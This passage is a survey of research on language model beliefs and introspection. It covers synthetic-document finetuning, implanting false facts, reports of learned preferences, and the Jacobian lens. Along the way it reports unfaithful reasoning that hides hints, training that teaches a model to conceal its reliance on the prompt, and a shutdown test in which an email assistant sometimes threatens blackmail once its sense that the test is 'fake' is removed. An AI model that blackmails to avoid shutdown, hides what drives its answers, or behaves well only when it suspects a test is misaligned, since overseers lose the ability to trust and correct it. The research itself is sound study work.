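A model might also accept a false claim because training has made it more willing to accept anything. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that SDF can have this effect, which they call *reality drift*. They trained models on documents about an AI system with some unusual habit, such as promoting itself or raising concerns about animal welfare. Then they asked whether unrelated people, companies and other things were real or fictional. For each one, *e*, they calculated

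$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. The original Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After SDF, the figures were 55% and 53%. The documents had nothing to do with either.

Training also narrowed the gap between truth probe scores for real and made-up things, from 30 percentage points to 9.7. In the models' answers, made-up things had come to seem more real, but in the probe results the main change was that real things seemed less so. The average probe score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

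This damage is largely avoidable. Starting each document with a marker, as Slocum and colleagues did, cut the average probability for made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, though it also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. Nutter and colleagues had more success by training the model at an earlier stage, before it became an assistant. They recorded how its weights changed, Δ, and added the same change to the assistant's weights:

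$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta$$

They compared this method with ordinary SDF on five false claims, stopping SDF early so that the models accepted the claims about equally often (82% and 84%). The difference between real and made-up things was 87 points in the original model, 81 after the transfer and 60 after ordinary SDF. A model can therefore learn a specific falsehood without losing much of its ability to tell what is real. Tests of an implanted claim should also cover unrelated falsehoods, because a model that accepts those too may have become less discriminating in general.

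### Teaching a model to accept facts in its prompt

The models that Slocum and colleagues prompted with a claim often abandoned it when challenged, but training can change how a model treats its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. A short statement of the relevant fact, inside a special tag, preceded each document. The loss excluded the tag and its contents, as SDF's loss excludes the marker, so the model learned to write documents consistent with whatever fact the tag contained. They then put new facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

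The *belief rate* is the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt anywhere, including in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts that the model had not seen in training, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond 100 added about 0.1 on average. Much of the increase carried over to false facts from other collections, including some facts that people had written, although the rates were lower.

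In one test, the tag in the prompt contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked how old Apple was, the trained model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", took the current year to be 2023 and answered 28. It used the date correctly in the calculation but wrongly said it remembered the date, which it had just read in the prompt.

A model that stops mentioning its prompt may still be following it as an instruction. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of responses acted on the fact after similar training, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt. In a more demanding test, Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B whether a fact was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model still affirmed the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models that had learned a single fact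 by ordinary SDF did so more often.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, which raised the belief rate under push-back to 55%. But the reward measures almost the same behavior as the belief rate, so a model could increase both by learning not to mention the prompt, without believing the fact any more than before. A high belief rate is therefore weaker evidence of belief after such training.

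Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked inside the model for signs that it represented the facts as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, and counted how many of the ten most prominent words at each layer related to falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". As the original model finished reading the tag, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In the model trained on documents, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so it no longer seemed to represent the facts as false.

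However, training had also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model may have become less inclined to evaluate the contents of its prompt without coming to believe them. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to give up more often under push-back on the facts that still produced more words about falsity (a rank correlation of −0.37). It apparently still had some doubt about those facts, although it had learned to answer as if it knew them.

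## Whether models can report preferences and knowledge they have learned

In synthetic document finetuning, the documents state the claim that researchers want the model to learn, so the model can answer questions by repeating what it has read. Models can also learn a pattern from examples that never describe it. People learn their first language this way, and most can't state its rules afterwards. According to the undescribed-disposition claim, models sometimes can't state the patterns they have learned this way either.

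### Rules that no training example states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The place was Paris, but none of the examples named it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify Paris from a nearby city.

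The model learned about five such places at once and, when asked directly, named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries. No training example mentioned food, so the model had apparently combined the city's identity with facts it had learned earlier.

In another task, the model was given only the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for many of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14, but did poorly on some that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work back from an output to the input, though the reversal curse might seem to rule this out. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to invert functions in general. It had no such general knowledge to lead it from an invented film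 to its director's name.

Some of what the models learned barely showed in their answers. After training on flips of a biased coin, they were poor at stating whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. But models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases.

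The models seem to have stored something like "City 50337 is Paris" during training, and probably did not recall the examples and work out the answer when asked. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing than it did after training.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether models could state facts about their own habits. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues report in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that Betley's team trained models on example choices that favoured either risk or caution, and that the models then described themselves accordingly. Models that the team trained to write code with security flaws described their code as insecure.

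In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suggest another explanation for the second result. Pretraining text may already connect insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code. Training on the code could then make those statements more likely through this learned association, and the model's description of itself would be correct without introspection.

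### Random preferences for fictitious characters

Plunkett and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character, and the weights never appeared in the training data.

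In a version with two attributes, suppose Prometheus gives noise a weight of 100 and room size a weight of −50 when choosing hotels, so he likes loud hotels with small rooms. The researchers rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1. Hotel A scores 0.75 on both attributes, and hotel B scores 0.25 on both. Hotel A is worth 100 × 0.75 − 50 × 0.75, or 37.5, and hotel B is worth 12.5, so the correct answer in training is "A".

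After training, the researchers give the model new pairs of hotels and find the weights *b<sub>i</sub>* that best fit its choices:

$$P(\text{model chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i b_i d_i}}$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is hotel A's rescaled value for attribute *i* minus hotel B's. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model how heavily it is weighting each attribute and average its replies. The model never chooses and reports in the same conversation, so it can't infer the weights from its earlier choices.

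This gives three sets of weights for each character: the intended ones *p*, the ones *p̂* that the choices imply, and the ones *p̃* that the model reports. Atkinson and colleagues, who later adopted this design, define two measures:

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p})$$

Suppose the model's choices for Prometheus imply weights of 100 for noise and −40 for size, but it reports −80 for noise and 60 for size, as a typical traveller might. Its decision performance is 1 and its faithfulness is −1. With only two attributes the correlation is always 1 or −1, but with five it can take any value from −1 to 1.

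Correlations also don't detect some errors. If the model reported 90 for noise and 80 for room size, its faithfulness for Prometheus would be 1, even though the report would wrongly imply that he likes large rooms.

Plunkett and colleagues obtained these correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Choices and reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
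| Choices and the reports of the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Choices and reports, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the accuracy of the trained models' reports. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. In people, the highest correlation researchers have found between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

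They also tested preferences they had not trained by asking the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and then to report the weights behind those choices. The correlation between choices and reports was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. Training on correct reports for the original characters raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.70.

This comparison measures stated and revealed preferences on the same scale, which Andric's study of altruism did not do. But the models presumably used common sense to choose Valjean's cereal, so another model could probably guess many of the same weights. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice in expressing weights as numbers. Comparing one model's choices with another model's reports would show how much of the agreement is due to common sense.

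### Choices that change before reports do

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. They trained the models using *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added at each layer while the original weights stay fixed. Every model learned the choices, with a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest came to report them accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation for this.

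All but the smallest model were somewhat faithful before training, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on arbitrary preferences then changed their choices before their reports. In the most closely studied version of Qwen3-32B, between the early checkpoint and one three times as far into training, faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83, while decision performance rose only from 0.82 to 0.92.

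The early drop in faithfulness did not appear when the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason in writing during the tests. Reasoning might have helped the model find out what it preferred, perhaps by imagining a few choices. It could also have changed the choices to match the reports more closely. The researchers tested the effect of reasoning in only one training run.

The delay is not universal either. Atkinson and colleagues trained two sizes of another open model, Gemma-4, with 15 combinations of settings. In Gemma-4 31B, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low throughout. Only this larger version showed both strong choices and accurate reports, which agrees with the Qwen3 results. However, further training did not make an unfaithful model faithful.

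### Where the network stores a preference

To find out what had changed between the two Qwen3-32B checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another and checked when the choices and reports stopped following the intended weights. The faithful checkpoint responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. Longer training apparently moved the preferences towards the start of the network.

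Atkinson and colleagues think this is what makes a preference reportable. Qwen3 already had some machinery for putting information into words before it learned about Prometheus. If a preference first enters the computation after that machinery has run, it can still influence the choice between "A" and "B" but not the report. Edited facts can fail for a similar reason, when a model identifies who a description refers to only after the layer that holds the new fact.

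The researchers tested the hypothesis by controlling where a model could store its preferences. Qwen3-14B did not report its preferences accurately when they trained adapters on all 40 layers. Its reports were much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its decision performance was still at least 0.75. Training only later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers changed the location directly and the reports changed with it. The experiment does not explain why ordinary training moves preferences to earlier layers in some models and not in others.

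If the hypothesis is right, a preference that a model can't report may be the same kind of state as one that it can. The same preference, learned from the same choices, might be reportable at one layer but not at another. Yet the early checkpoint also fits a modest version of the two-state reading. The trained preferences governed its choices, while something else, perhaps common sense left over from pretraining, influenced its reports more.

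### Accurate reports that are not grounded

A faithful self-report matches what the model does. A *grounded* self-report also comes from the state that produces the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

Training can easily produce reports that are accurate but not grounded. Learning from Prometheus's choices might change Qwen3 in two separate ways, making it choose loud hotels and making it say that he likes noise. The report would be correct, but if someone removed the first change, the model would still say he likes noise while choosing quiet hotels. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already acknowledged that their models' accurate descriptions might be a separate effect of the same training data.

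A model can also report correctly about itself by inferring the answer from evidence that anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature. But later work found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

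The separate conversations in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment prevented this kind of inference, but they could not rule out causal bypassing.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for signs that choices and reports had a common cause inside the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small extra adapter on the early checkpoint of Qwen3-32B and another on the late one. Both models in each pair chose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for those built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for those built on the late one.

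They then estimated how much each part of the extra adapter contributed to the answer by gradually turning the adapter up from zero to full strength. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then calculated the cosine between the two lists of contributions. This cosine, which they call *attribution similarity*, is high when the same parts matter for both tasks. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

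In the faithful models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for choices, as the hypothesis about late storage would predict.

Because such scores are only estimates, the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Shared weights make two unrelated changes a less likely explanation, though they do not prove that every report was grounded.

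However, every faithful model in this comparison was built on the late checkpoint, so longer training could have raised both faithfulness and attribution similarity without one depending on the other. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint. Characters that the checkpoint described more faithfully tended to have higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.20, and its plausible range extended almost to zero.

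The scores also varied too much to classify an individual model with confidence. Some faithful models had low attribution similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest these could be correct confabulators, which give accurate reports through a separate mechanism.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to compare a model with an outsider that has studied it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to reply at once, without reasoning in writing.

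Models were bad at reporting their learned preferences and knowledge at first. Researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new sets of questions.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
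| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% as it was given more examples. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude, which changed its behaviour without explicitly teaching it about the change. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

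Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs part of the task internally, produces "Fuji" and then outputs its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also make the ability quite different from describing a preference. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could predict its choice in this way without any information about why it makes that choice.

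The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict a real weakness: whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish introspection. They looked for the same advantage between models that are almost identical, including versions of a model called OLMo that differ only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences:

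$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure compared the probabilities of the model's two possible answers to questions such as which sentence was better English.

Models did well both when they answered questions about language and when they were tested on the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Across the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation between a model's answers and its own sentence probabilities was never above 0.25. Its answers also predicted the probabilities of a near-identical model about as well as its own. Song and colleagues repeated the test with next-word predictions and again found that a model's answers were no better at predicting its own probabilities, even in nonsense sentences. They conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about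 language is distinct from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities.

This is some of the clearest support for the two-state reading, but it has limits. The models had not been trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at prediction before such training. Leaving out the pairs on which nearly all models agreed probably lowered the correlations. More importantly, the questions were about English, not the model, so a model that applied the rules of grammar correctly would have answered them well whatever probabilities it gave the sentences. The results are therefore better evidence against using such questions to measure a model's probabilities than against the possibility that a model could report them.

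Researchers could apply the same control to Prometheus's hotels by training two copies of one model on the same choices in different random orders. The copies would probably end up with slightly different preferences. If each copy's reports matched its own choices better than the other copy's, the reports would have to depend on something in that copy, not only on the examples both learned from.

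## Which internal states a model can put into words

Researchers can also ask a model how it worked something out and compare its explanation with what happened inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

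Haiku had probably learned its explanation from people's writing about arithmetic. The explanation was a good description of how to add, but it had little to do with how the model added. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare this mismatch with the explanations people invent for their own mental processes.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for their choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning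 mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

A model that doesn't mention the hint may still have been able to. To find out what a model could report, researchers need to look for representations that are ready to be put into words, whether or not the model goes on to express them.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which internal states a model can put into words. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation would tend to make the model say, immediately or later. Sutradhar and Roger used it to look for doubt about false facts.

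The researchers start by measuring how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the vectors at the last layer, both for the same token and for every later one. This is a derivative. Since an activation is a long list of numbers, the derivative is a table, known as a Jacobian matrix, which shows how much each number at the last layer responds to each number at the earlier one. They average this table over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts:

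$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here **h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and 𝔼 stands for the average. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and apply the step that normally produces the model's next word:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

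In this formula, "norm" rescales the vector, the matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the lens's description of the activation.

An activation might affect a later word because of something peculiar to one text. Averaging across unrelated texts removes most such effects and keeps the ones that recur, so the lens finds what the model is generally ready to put into words.

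An older tool, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and applies the final step directly to an earlier layer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens.

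### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more of these directions than numbers in an activation, so some combination of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define *J-space* as the set of activations they can build by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. Beyond about 25, another direction typically improved the fit no more than a random one would.

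The J-space part of a real activation is the closest point in the J-space, and the non-J-space part is the remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses a direction, the researchers swap it with another. Suppose that an activation consists of 3 units of the "spider" direction, 0.5 units of the "ant" direction and a remainder **r**. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

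$$3\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{spider}} + 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{ant}} + \mathbf{r} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{spider}} + 3\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{ant}} + \mathbf{r}$$

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers and just showed the next word in the last few, so the results come mainly from the layers in between.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

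In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

This result is not very surprising, because the lens finds directions that make words more likely. To test whether the J-space has a special role in reports, Gurnee and colleagues also obtained the model's representation of each concept without the lens, from its activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. Only 6–7% of the variation in these representations lay in the J-space, but swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time.

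Models can also bring a concept into the J-space when told to. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and "lemon", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote the same text in both cases.

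This control is imperfect. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when it was never mentioned. People also have trouble when they try not to think of something, such as a white bear.

The question also affects what enters the J-space. In one test, researchers asked a model either to predict the next word of a story or to say when its events took place, then gave it the story. As the model read, "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time. The model still used the past tense correctly when predicting the next word, so it had the information in both cases, but it made that information ready to report only when the question asked for it.

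### Reasoning without writing

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

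Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "ant" before it had worked out "6". This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains a little of "6".

Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder, using representations of the middle step again obtained without the lens. They also swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space directions at their normal values, so that the new concept couldn't enter the J-space later.

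| What the swap changed | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore also passed through the J-space.

A model can use the same representation to answer several questions. Swapping "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the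 swaps. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

These swaps changed no stored facts. The model still had to retrieve "Beijing" from its weights, and a learned link between China and Beijing would be enough for that. The J-space seems to provide the cue for this retrieval, so a model that can recall a fact only when cued by the right word may be able to supply that word itself, without writing it down.

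Opus 4.5 also carried out longer calculations this way. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda cautions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the lens finds the quantities a model is using and reveals little about how it computes them. A model might correctly report that it reached 21 on the way to 49, but say it added 4 and 17 by the method taught in school even if it had added them differently.

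### What a model can do without the J-space

If the J-space is needed only for some tasks, changing it should not affect the others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the old currency, it named the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

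The model could still look back at the Spanish text when it continued the passage, which may be why the swap had no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by making the swap at every position. They gave the model passages with lines of a regular width, which it had to track to continue the text correctly. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

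The researchers also removed the contents of the J-space more generally. At each token, across a range of layers, they deleted the ten strongest directions, except those for the words the model was most likely to say next. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero when they used the widest range of layers. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and recognise ungrammatical sentences about as well as before. But it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets.

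The results for recall were mixed, although Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. Scores held up on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. As with reversed facts, recognising an answer seems easier than recalling it. Trivia questions also often describe their subject without naming it, so some may need a silent intermediate step.

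With its J-space removed, the model did much better on school maths problems when it could reason in writing than when it had to answer at once. Writing partly made up for the loss, apparently because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that language models have automatic processing their reports don't draw on. They give the two-state reading a possible mechanism, because changing "Spanish" to "French" in one place altered what the model said about the passage without altering how it wrote. But the researchers created that conflict, since the model wrote in Spanish and called it Spanish before they intervened. To explain a case such as a biased choice of job applicant, they would have to find a similar conflict that arose in ordinary training.

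### Unspoken representations that affect behaviour

A model may be able to report a representation that affects its behavior, yet never mention it in its answer. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It did not blackmail him. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

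One interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda thinks this experiment is less reliable than the swaps, because removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake". Without such words in its own text, the model may be more likely to treat the situation as real, whether or not it recognised the test at the start.

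Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained it on. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during these conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Nanda found the result interesting but weak evidence for the J-space account, since other theories of how models work could have suggested the same training.

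### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed their central idea from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain in parallel, without the person being aware of them. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace and becomes available to the other processes, so the person can report it, reason with it and use it to control her actions.

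Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They think a conscious machine would need two distinct abilities: making information available throughout the system and monitoring its own states. In their view, the J-space demonstrates the first and shows early signs of the second. For example, the word "damn" appeared in the lens after the model failed to suppress a thought.

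They also suggested further experiments while Anthropic was finishing the paper. In one, a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which together imply France. The model had to either name the country or name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Apparently, the model could produce "France" from the clues without the early representation, but needed that representation to avoid saying it. This resembles the way an automatic response takes over when a person can't exert control.

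In another experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", sometimes with several unrelated words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The model may therefore link adjacent words automatically but need the J-space to retain the first word across a gap.

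Dehaene and Naccache also identify several differences from the brain. Activity in the human workspace sustains itself through loops between brain regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can get something like a loop only by reading the text it has already written. Dehaene and Naccache also expect information to enter a workspace in an all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model blends of two country names. The early layers represented the blend in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other.

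The J-space also seems to hold more at once than a person's working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. About 25 of its directions are active, but several may express the same idea, and later analyses found only about six distinct ideas at a time.

### Doubts about the workspace and attempts to repeat the results

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations in language models are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations belong to a single system. Each might have become reportable in its own way and affect the rest of the network separately, whereas a workspace would need shared machinery that controls what enters it and what happens next.

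Gurnee and colleagues found that far more parts of the network interact with J-space directions than with ordinary ones. Butlin and colleagues reply that this could be because the lens selects directions with large effects on later output. They also expect the J-space to miss part of any real workspace, because it contains only concepts that correspond to single tokens. For example, it might have no direction for "sheepdog" but several for "dog".

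Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B:

- Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly.
- The model could bring concepts into the J-space on instruction to a moderate extent.
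- Experiments on intermediate concepts in another language worked, both for reading the concepts and for changing the answer.
- Attempts to reproduce the results on planned rhymes and on arithmetic failed.

Swapping the middle step of two-step questions had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If Qwen represents "France" and "Paris" similarly, swapping "France" may work because it also changes "Paris", and the model may not be reasoning in two steps. Qwen is also a weaker model than Claude, and Nanda doesn't rule out mistakes in his experiments. His results therefore support the existence of reportable intermediate concepts outside Claude more strongly than they support every detail of the J-space.

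### Asking a model about an injected concept

In the experiments on silent reasoning, the researchers observed the model's internal states themselves. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could notice such a state and describe it. He requires four things of an introspective report:

1. *Accuracy*: it describes the state correctly.
2. *Grounding*: it would have been different if the state had been different.
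3. *Internality*: the model doesn't infer the state from text that it has already written.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it.

The last condition excludes a model that starts to write "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because something has made that word more likely. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that a model meets this condition. He looked for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it detected an injected thought, a question it can't answer just by saying the word.

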